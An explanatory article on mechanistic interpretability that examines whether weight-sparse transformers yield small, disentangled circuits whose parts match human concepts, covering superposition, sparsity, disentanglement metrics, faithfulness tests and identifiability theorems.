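# Disentangled circuits in language models, and whether sparsity makes their parts match human concepts

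## Features, circuits and two kinds of sparsity

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets its numerical parameters, often billions of them, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover this procedure from the parameters, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to its source code. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are the parts of a network that each carry out one behaviour, such as closing a string in computer code with the right kind of quote mark. A circuit counts as disentangled when it is small, it is separate from the circuits for other behaviours, and each of its parts has a single role.

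Such circuits are hard to find in ordinary models because most of the neurons seem to serve many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The researchers therefore trained models in which almost every connection has a strength of zero, and reported that many parts of the resulting circuits correspond to natural concepts. To judge that claim, we need to know what the parts of a language model are and why, in an ordinary model, they so often don't correspond to any concept.

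### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This description follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A tokenizer first splits the text into a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and each entry is called a residual channel.

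Layers alternate between attention and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), and each layer affects later ones only through the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product back in.

Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and at each position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores into proportions $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head then averages the values in those proportions:

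$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

A final matrix writes $r_i$ into the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what the information is. An attention channel is one entry of a query, key or value vector.

The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of residual channels, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds multiples of the result to residual channels. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. After the final layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

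Weights stay the same on every text once training has ended. Activations, the values that neurons and channels take, change with every token.

### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, but a more exact definition is surprisingly hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature. The second, any concept that humans understand, is too narrow because a protein-folding network might represent a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. The third, which they use as their working definition, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular. The choice matters here because if features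 were human concepts by definition, nobody could test whether they match human concepts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues also assume that features correspond to directions. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their directions. Each neuron is one axis of the activation space. If a feature's direction lies along that axis and no other feature's direction has a component along it, the neuron responds only to that feature and is called monosemantic.

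Many neurons are not like this. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another example there is a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are polysemantic. (How common they are in language models became a matter of dispute in 2026.)

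A neuron can be polysemantic simply because the features lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Suppose two features each lie along the axis of a different neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the opposite rotation restores the original arrangement, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. There is no reason to expect features in the residual stream of an ordinary transformer to line up with individual channels, because one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the weight matrices to compensate, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and note that it encourages features to line up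 with neurons without forcing them to.

Weight sparsity limits the number of nonzero weights. Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros generally makes those zeros nonzero, so this limit makes some axes better than others, including in the residual stream.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the other explanation of polysemantic neurons. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and no rotation can undo the overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder can recover the strength of each feature to within a stated tolerance. Without this requirement, overlapping features would count as stored even if the information were lost.

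A small case shows how it works. Place three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. If feature 1 is present at strength 1 and the other two are absent, the stored vector is $(1, 0)$ and the three readings are $1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. The last two readings are nonzero even though features 2 and 3 are absent, which is called interference. A ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, which gives the correct values, $(1, 0, 0)$. The same holds for any feature at any positive strength, so two dimensions can store three features without error when only one is present at a time.

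The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $0$, so both features are recovered at half their strength. If all three are at strength 1, their directions cancel and the stored vector is $(0, 0)$, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Whether storing features this way is worthwhile depends on how often they occur together. If each feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any feature has two or more.

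Neither axis of the plane corresponds to a single feature here. The first coordinate is $1$ for feature 1 and $-0.5$ for features 2 and 3. The second is zero for feature 1 and has opposite signs for features 2 and 3. Both "neurons" would therefore look polysemantic if inspected one at a time.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that training produces arrangements of this sort. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. When a network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, and the features were always present, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all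 five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the triangle above is the best arrangement. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never helps, because nothing removes the interference.

These results come from tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The pressure towards superposition could still be strong in a large model, because a space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. They conjecture that an ordinary network noisily imitates a much larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, one might try to train the larger, sparser network directly.

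### Circuits, nodes and edges

Olah, Goh and colleagues introduced circuits in *Zoom In* (2020), where they looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons in image models. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example of a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the score of "Prize". The circuit consists of the head, the neuron and the connections between them. Heimersheim and Nanda add that most researchers do not claim to have found the smallest set of components that could perform the task.

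A circuit's measured size depends on what counts as a component. Some studies use whole attention heads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the OpenAI models, defines nodes at the finest level, as individual neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of individual residual channels. An edge is a single nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one, has three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

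### Two kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" means "mostly zero", and in a neural network either the weights or the activations can be mostly zero. The two properties are independent. Let four neurons read from four residual channels whose current values are $x = (1, 2, 1, 1)$, and compare two weight matrices, with one row for each neuron:

$$
W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
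\qquad
W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 2 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

After a ReLU, $W_A$ gives the activations $(4, 0, 1, 3)$ and $W_B$ gives $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. $W_A$ has sparse weights (4 of 16 are nonzero) but three of its four neurons are active, while $W_B$ has no zero weights and only one active neuron. The number of nonzero entries is usually called L0, so the weights of $W_A$ have an L0 of 4 and the activations that $W_B$ produces have an L0 of 1.

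The two kinds of sparsity make a network easier to understand in different ways. Activation sparsity leaves few active units to explain on any one input, though each may depend on every channel in the layer. With weight sparsity, each unit has only a few connections to trace, and they are the same on every input. The OpenAI models have both, but their weights are much sparser than their activations. In the sparsest of these models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, whereas in a dense model almost every weight is. Gao and colleagues describe the activation sparsity as mild, with 1 activation in 4 nonzero at each node location.

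Gao and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense, although people often call them sparse. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts", so most of the weights are not used for that token. They still count as dense because those weights are nonzero and are used for other tokens, and because each neuron in an expert connects to practically every residual channel.

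### Ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders

To find out whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers overwrite its activation and see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but somewhat arbitrary. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on all ordinary text, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the neuron's role. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over some set of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes the information that varies across those texts and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends on the choice of texts. Gao and colleagues average over the whole training distribution.

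Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different prompt. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save an activation, insert it into the Colosseum run, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Patching is more precise than ablation, but it can't detect the processing of anything the two prompts share. In this example, it would miss a component that only registers that the answer should be a place.

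A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another way to deal with polysemantic neurons. It is a second network trained on the activations of an existing model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, $x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few nonzero strengths. If the model stores rare features in superposition, researchers hope the learned directions $d_i$ will match the directions of those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains this argument. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.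 An SAE leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so a circuit built from its features may partly reflect the SAE. Gao and colleagues give this objection as a reason for their own approach.

OpenAI's approach changes the model itself by limiting each neuron to a few connections. Such a neuron cannot read a concept that is spread over hundreds of residual channels, so training should favour models that keep each concept in one place. But the constraint applies only to the number of connections, not to what the units represent. A network could in principle satisfy it with units that have simple wiring but no meaning anyone could put into words. OpenAI calls the expectation that a sparsely connected network will be easier to understand its "central research bet". Whether the units of such a network will match concepts people have names for is an empirical question, and the bet depends on the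 answer.

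## What makes a circuit disentangled, and how it is measured

Gao and colleagues say that their sparse OpenAI models contain "small, disentangled circuits". The word "disentangled" already had a fairly exact meaning in representation learning, the study of how networks encode their inputs. That meaning includes properties that the main measurements on these models don't cover.

### One factor per unit, one unit per factor

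Suppose a program draws pictures of faces from four settings, called factors of variation: face size, hairstyle, eye colour and expression. A network receives only the pictures and compresses each one into a short list of numbers, called its code. In a fully disentangled code, the numbers correspond one-to-one with the factors, so changing the eye colour changes only one number.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) separates three criteria within this ideal. Disentanglement, in the narrow sense, means that each variable in the code captures at most one factor. Completeness means that each factor is captured by a single variable. Informativeness is how accurately one can predict the factors from the code. For example, if two variables track only eye colour, the code is disentangled but incomplete. If one variable tracks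 both eye colour and hairstyle, and no other variable tracks either, the code is complete for those two factors but entangled.

To score a code, they train one regressor per factor to predict that factor, and record how much each variable contributes to the prediction. Let $P_{ij}$ be the importance of variable $i$ for factor $j$, as a share of that variable's importance for all $K$ factors. The disentanglement score of variable $i$ is one minus the entropy of its shares:

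$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij} .$$

A variable scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With four factors, a variable that matters equally for two and not for the others scores 0.5. The overall score weights each variable by its total importance, so unused variables hardly count. Completeness applies the same formula to how each factor's importance is spread across the variables.

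Eastwood and Williams tried this on rendered images of a teapot with five factors, two viewing angles and three colour intensities. With random forests as the predictors, the code from principal component analysis, a classical linear method, had a disentanglement score of 0.50, and the code from a neural network called InfoGAN had 0.91. With linear regressors, the two codes scored 0.29 and 0.75. The score therefore depends partly on the regressor used to measure it, even when the true factors are known. One of the viewing angles covers a full circle, and the codes tended to spread it over several variables that resembled its sine and cosine. A low completeness score can therefore reflect the shape of a factor rather than a fault in the network.

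There is also a case in which two of the criteria stop working. If the data depend on a linear combination of factors with a spherically symmetric distribution, the data determine the factors only up to a rotation. Informativeness still makes sense there, but disentanglement and completeness do not, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. (A later theorem extends the difficulty to unsupervised learning in general.)

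These terms have never been used consistently. *DCI-ES* (2022) notes that completeness "has also been called *compactness*", and *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) follows earlier work in using "disentanglement" both for the narrow criterion and for all three criteria together. Claims about circuits have much the same ambiguity.

### Carrying the criteria over to circuits

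In a circuit, nodes take the place of code variables. The counterpart of the factors is less obvious, because nobody has a list of those that generated a large collection of Python code. One option is to treat each task as a factor. Disentanglement then means that a node serves only one task, completeness means that a task needs few nodes, and informativeness means that those nodes perform the task well. The other option is to treat concepts as factors, in which case disentanglement means that each node stands for one concept.

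Eastwood and Williams measure what an outside regressor can extract from a representation. This isn't quite enough to evaluate a circuit, which is a claim about what the network itself uses. Testing that claim requires interventions.

A disentangled circuit is compact, separate from the circuits for other tasks, and made of nodes that each have one role. People making claims about such circuits also assume a fourth property, faithfulness, meaning that the circuit shows what the whole model computes. Researchers measure these four properties in different ways, and a circuit can score well on one and badly on another.

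### Compactness

Gao and colleagues mainly measure interpretability by counting edges. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit they could find with a task loss of 0.15 nats, and counted the remaining edges. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent would have this loss. The target loss has to be the same for every model, since one can always shrink a circuit by letting it make more mistakes.

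They then take the geometric mean over the tasks. For three circuits with 9, 40 and 300 edges it is

$$\sqrt[3]{9 \times 40 \times 300} \approx 48 ,$$

while the arithmetic mean is about 116. The largest circuit dominates the arithmetic mean: cutting it from 300 edges to 100 lowers that mean to 50, whereas cutting the smallest from 9 edges to 3 lowers it only to 114. Either cut brings the geometric mean down to 33, because it responds to proportional changes. That is a sensible choice when circuits differ in size by a factor of 30 or more. The price is that a mean of 48 gives no hint that one of the tasks still needs 300 edges, which is a lot for a person to follow.

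An edge count from pruning is an upper bound, because the search may have missed a smaller circuit. Gao and colleagues found that their learned pruning produced far smaller circuits, at every target loss, than a baseline that ranked nodes by estimated importance. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if the same search works equally well on both. With that caveat, the circuits in their sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of comparable pretraining loss.

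### Separation from other tasks

Gao and colleagues reason that in an interpretable model "individual behaviors should be implemented by compact standalone circuits", and they infer from the small size of their circuits that the model has learned disentangled circuits for different tasks. But a circuit's size has no bearing on whether it stands alone. Gao and colleagues do not report in the 2025 paper how many nodes the 20 circuits share, or whether deleting one task's circuit leaves the other tasks intact.

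The gap appears in a small example where two networks each have four neurons, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and perform two tasks, closing strings and closing brackets. The usual measure of overlap between two sets of nodes is the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons used for strings | $a, b$ | $a, b$ |
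| Neurons used for brackets | $c, d$ | $a, b$ |
| Size of each circuit | 2 | 2 |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disentanglement (narrow sense) | 1 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 0 | 1 |
| Result of deleting $a$ and $b$ | Strings fail, brackets survive | Both fail |

The scores are calculated by treating each task as a factor and assuming that it depends equally on every neuron it uses. No average of circuit sizes can distinguish these networks. In Eastwood and Williams's terms, an edge count at a fixed task loss measures completeness at a fixed level of informativeness, but it does not measure disentanglement in the narrow sense.

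Circuits for different tasks overlap to some extent, but how much is unknown. Gao and colleagues say that concepts are often spread across nodes that also perform other tasks, especially in the more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models. Two circuits of 50 nodes drawn at random from 10,000 would share only 0.25 nodes on average, but real circuits are not random draws. Several of the 20 tasks, for example, involve deciding whether a colon comes next, so their circuits probably share some nodes.

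For dense models there are figures. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Besides the Jaccard index they use a specificity gap. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the gap is

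$$\Delta_A^A - \operatorname*{mean}_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

A gap near zero means performance on a task falls as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find them. For circuits made of single neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but unstable. Typically, only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for one example recurred in at least half of the task's examples. The pruning method of Gao and colleagues avoids this instability because it keeps the same nodes for every prompt in a task.

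The overlap between two circuits is hard to interpret without a baseline. Li and Subramani found that two methods applied to the same task and model gave circuits of heads and MLP blocks with a Jaccard index of only 0.23. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. If the circuits for two tasks were found with different methods, a low overlap could therefore come from the methods rather than the tasks. Sampling noise can also lower the overlap, so *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) extracts one circuit from each half of a task's examples. Circuits for different tasks are distinct only if they overlap less than these two circuits do. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the circuits for any two of the study's grading tasks shared about half of their components or more.

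Overlap is sometimes desirable. Two tasks may both depend on whether the current token is inside a string, and a model that computes this once and uses it twice is easier to understand than one that computes it twice. Li and Subramani raise this possibility themselves. A shared node is a common subroutine rather than a tangle if it does the same job in both tasks.

### One role per node

The usual way to measure a node's role is to write a label for it, such as "inside a double-quoted string", and test how well the label predicts the node's activation. The test has to use text from the whole training distribution. On prompts from a string-closing task, a node may appear to respond only to quotes because those prompts contain none of the other things it responds to.

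Gao and colleagues made this check by eye, so it gives no number that could be compared between models. For nodes in the string-closing circuit, they looked at documents from the top and bottom 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent of activations over the full pretraining data. One residual channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They describe this channel as cherry-picked, and say that some nodes in the circuit are exactly monosemantic on the pretraining data and others are not. They call randomly chosen nodes "somewhat interpretable".

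*Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of language models with sparse activations in the MLP layers, bases its claim of "highly monosemantic neurons" on an automated label score of 0.866. Automated scoring can cover every neuron in a model, but any weakness in the program that writes and grades the labels also affects the scores.

### Faithfulness

Two ablation tests are standard. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating the circuit alone ruins performance. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits pass both tests. The sufficiency result is less informative because their pruning procedure already searches for nodes that reach the target loss with the rest of the model ablated. Necessity is a more independent check, but removing any part of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with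 that from ablating a random set of other nodes, equal in number and of the same types. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* develops statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far it localises that behaviour, and whether it is minimal, and applies them to six circuits from earlier research.

These tests show which nodes matter but leave open what the nodes compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter method, which starts from an explicit hypothesis about each node. Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node $A$ represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node $B$ whether the second is, and node $D$ whether at least one of them is, while node $C$ is irrelevant. The hypothesis has to meet two conditions:

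1. Activations that are equivalent under the hypothesis must be interchangeable. Both 5 and 8 are greater than 3, so while the network runs on (5, 6, 7), node $A$ can take the activation it had on (8, 0, 4) and performance should not change.
2. An activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis must be replaceable by its value on any other input. Node $C$ can therefore take its activation from an input chosen at random.

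The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits in a single run. If performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

The second condition is stricter than mean ablation. The mean, like zero, can be a value that the node never takes in normal operation, whereas a randomly chosen activation is always realistic. For example, if a node's activation is always either 0 or 10, its mean falls somewhere in between. Redwood Research argue that using a randomly chosen activation, unlike deleting the node, tests the actual claim that the node carries no information relevant to the task.

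Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Interchangeability held for some tasks and failed for others. They did not require the circuits to still work under random replacement, which early experiments showed was a much harder test than mean ablation. They argue that unrealistic activations should harm performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Later stress tests found circuits for which this reasoning fails.

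Causal scrubbing checks only which inputs a node treats as equivalent. The hypotheses that $A$ represents "the first number is greater than 3" and "the first number is 3 or less" divide the inputs in the same way, so the test can't distinguish them. A vague hypothesis also permits few replacements, so it passes easily but explains little about the network.

### Concept or artefact

A node could belong to a compact, separate and faithful circuit, and have a single role, without matching any human concept. The claim that nodes match natural concepts therefore needs further evidence, and the tests for it also show how a node or its label can be an artefact.

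A unit first needs a short label that predicts its behaviour on text not used to write the label. The label must be short because a long enough one could list every token on which the unit is active. Testing on new text is necessary because a label can fit a sample by luck, especially if someone tries many labels and keeps the best. A label that fails this test describes only the sample, and its apparent meaning comes from the labelling procedure. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, built both requirements into a test for single weights. They also reject any label that applies to more than half of all token positions, because otherwise "any token" would count as a perfect account of where a weight matters.

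The label should also hold over the unit's whole range of activation. A neuron might be most active on academic citations and half as active on Korean text. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would call it a citation neuron, because those examples would leave out the Korean text. Activations also vary in size, but a label such as "inside a list" allows only two possibilities. To see how much the sizes matter, Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with a two-valued step function and measured the loss on each task. Performance held up on many tasks, though the results were very noisy. Some nodes that did not fit two values were still understandable, such as one with three levels for text outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list.

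At a constant total number of parameters, circuits shrink as more of the weights become zero, but in the same experiment the reduction to two values generally worked better when more of the weights were nonzero. Whether extra weight sparsity helps interpretability therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures is used.

The label also has to match the unit's causal role. A neuron that is active inside quoted strings may help close them, affect only the indentation of the next line, or have no effect. One can test this by ablating the unit only where the label applies, then only where it does not. If the label is right, nearly all of the damage comes from the first ablation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test for single weights is similar. The ablations should be run on the whole model, because pruning changes the remaining nodes' inputs, and a node might acquire a clear role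 only after the rest of the network has been frozen. That role would then be an artefact of the pruning.

Finally, labels need a control, because a capable language model can suggest a label for almost any set of examples. A success rate of 20 per cent, for example, means little without the rate for units where no match is expected. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use dense models as controls, which suits the claim that weight sparsity makes units easier to label. Dense models are a weaker check on artefacts of the sparsity constraint itself. A unit with only three or four inputs may respond to a few recognisable tokens just because it has so few connections, whatever the model learned. An equally sparse network with random weights would show how many labels this effect produces without training.

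A unit can fail the label test without being an artefact. If a protein-folding network had a unit representing a structure no chemist has noticed, that unit would fail the test even though it might be essential to the network's computation. Poor labels are evidence that a unit doesn't match a human concept, but only the causal tests can show whether it is part of the model's computation.

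## Theoretical arguments for and against

A limit on nonzero weights could lead to units that match concepts for two reasons. The limit favours some axes of the residual stream over others, and a concept spread over many channels takes more of the allowed weights to use. It is much less certain that the favoured axes correspond to human concepts.

### Why zeros single out axes

Let $x$ be the residual stream and $Q$ a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$, and every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. Each layer then receives

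$$(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top)(Qx) = W_{\text{in}}\,x ,$$

which is what it received before, and the model computes the same function.

Most transformers also normalise the stream before each layer. The OpenAI models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so the argument still holds, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the channels, which treats one direction differently from the rest. However, *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm one. Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm so that zero would have a privileged meaning in the stream, since subtracting a mean would turn zeros into other numbers.

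Now take two neurons that each read one channel, and rotate the stream by 45 degrees:

$$
W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
WQ^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & 1.41 \\ -2.12 & 2.12 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

If the stream is $(1, 1)$, the neurons receive $(2, 3)$. After the rotation, the stream is $(0, 1.41)$ and the neurons still receive $(2, 3)$, but the matrix has four nonzero entries instead of two. A model limited to two nonzero entries could therefore use only the first arrangement. The more common penalty on the sum of squared weights is the same for both arrangements, because the sum is 13 in each case. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) notes that no rotation changes this sum.

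Reordering the channels, or reversing the sign of a channel together with the weights that read and write it, changes neither the function nor L0. Rescaling a channel also leaves L0 unchanged, but in these models it can change the function, because it changes the size by which RMSNorm divides all the channels. *DOTResize* (2025) notes more generally that RMSNorm is compatible with rotations but not with arbitrary invertible matrices. Reordering, sign changes and rescaling matter little for interpretation, since a channel that doubles in size or changes sign still tracks the same property.

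MLP neurons already have a privileged basis, so the argument matters most for the residual stream. In the OpenAI models, both weight sparsity and mild activation sparsity single out axes there. The activation sparsity comes from a function called AbsTopK, which keeps only the largest values at each node location, and rotating the stream changes which values are largest. If the channels turn out to match concepts, AbsTopK may be part of the reason.

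A more basic problem is that L0 favours the axes along which the weights are sparsest, and these may not be the axes of the concepts. Suppose the two concepts in the example lie along the diagonals of the plane, so that each neuron reads a mixture of both. The sparsest reading matrix is still the diagonal one, so each channel now holds a mixture. The concepts get their own channels only if later layers mostly use them one at a time.

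### The cost of spreading a concept

The second argument, from Gao and colleagues, is that spreading a concept across more channels uses more connections. If one neuron writes a concept and three others read it, the concept needs 4 edges when it occupies one channel and 40 when it occupies ten. A dense model has the extra 36 weights anyway, but in a sparse model, using them leaves fewer for other computations.

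Scarce edges push a model towards completeness (few channels per concept), but they do not directly encourage disentanglement in the narrow sense (few concepts per channel). Whether a model can give every concept its own channel depends on how many channels it has.

Weight sparsity helps here because it allows a model to become wider without gaining nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights ($L_0$) has fewer of them per neuron and more possible positions for them. Specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly $L_0 \log N$ bits, where $N$ is the total number of parameters. Going from 10 million to 1 billion parameters raises the number of bits needed to locate each nonzero weight from about 23 to about 30. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses the same idea to improve performance by spreading a fixed number of weights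 over more neurons, which reduces the interference between features.

### Why disentanglement needs assumptions

Both arguments depend on how concepts happen to be connected, and a theorem from representation learning explains why some such dependence is unavoidable. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) consider a method that is given only data, such as pictures of faces, and must recover the independent factors $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$ behind them. They prove that for two or more factors there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. The same pictures could therefore have been generated from $z$ or from $f(z)$. A code that is perfectly disentangled for one is completely entangled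 for the other, and the pictures contain no evidence about which is right.

The proof constructs $f$ explicitly:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. Independent standard normal variables are spherically symmetric, so their distribution doesn't change.
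4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Suppose face size is at its 50th percentile and eye colour, on some scale, is at its 84th. The corresponding standard normal values are 0 and 1. A 45-degree rotation turns them into $-0.71$ and $0.71$, which are the 24th and 76th percentiles. If face size rises to the 84th percentile and eye colour stays the same, both entries of the code change, to the 50th and 92nd percentiles. Eastwood and Williams had noticed this problem for spherically symmetric factors, and the first two steps extend it to any independent factors with a probability density. The theorem does not cover correlated factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

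Locatello et al. (2019) conclude that a method needs assumptions about the model to single out one solution, and assumptions about the data to make that solution the right one. Their experiments support this. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets, and found that random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without access to the true factors, they could not tell which models were well disentangled.

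A language model is trained to predict text rather than to recover hidden factors, but it faces much the same problem, because the training loss is identical for every rotation of a dense model's residual stream. The L0 limit on nonzero weights supplies the assumption about the model. The assumption about the data would be that the computation behind text has the fewest connections when its units are human concepts.

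### When sparse dependencies are enough

Under some conditions, assuming sparsity does identify the true factors. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) study factors that change over time and affect one another sparsely. In their example, a video shows a tree, a robot and a ball. The tree's position depends only on its own previous position, the robot's on its own and the tree's (it may run into the tree), and the ball's on all three, which makes six dependencies out of a possible nine. Suppose a learned code replaces the positions of the tree and the ball with their sum and difference. Each of these depends on all three previous variables. So does the robot's position, because recovering the tree's previous position requires both the sum and the difference. This entangled code has nine dependencies, so a penalty on their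 number would rule it out.

Their theorem guarantees, under demanding conditions, that the learned factors equal the true ones up to reordering and, in the simplest case, shifting and rescaling. The observations must determine the factors, the learned model must reproduce the data distribution exactly, and its dependency graph must have no more edges than the true graph. The true dynamics must also be complex enough, and each factor's connections must distinguish it from all the others. Two factors with the same causes and the same effects fail this last condition. Some of the conditions may be stricter than necessary. In simulations that violated one of them, the sparsity penalty still improved disentanglement in all but one case, though by less.

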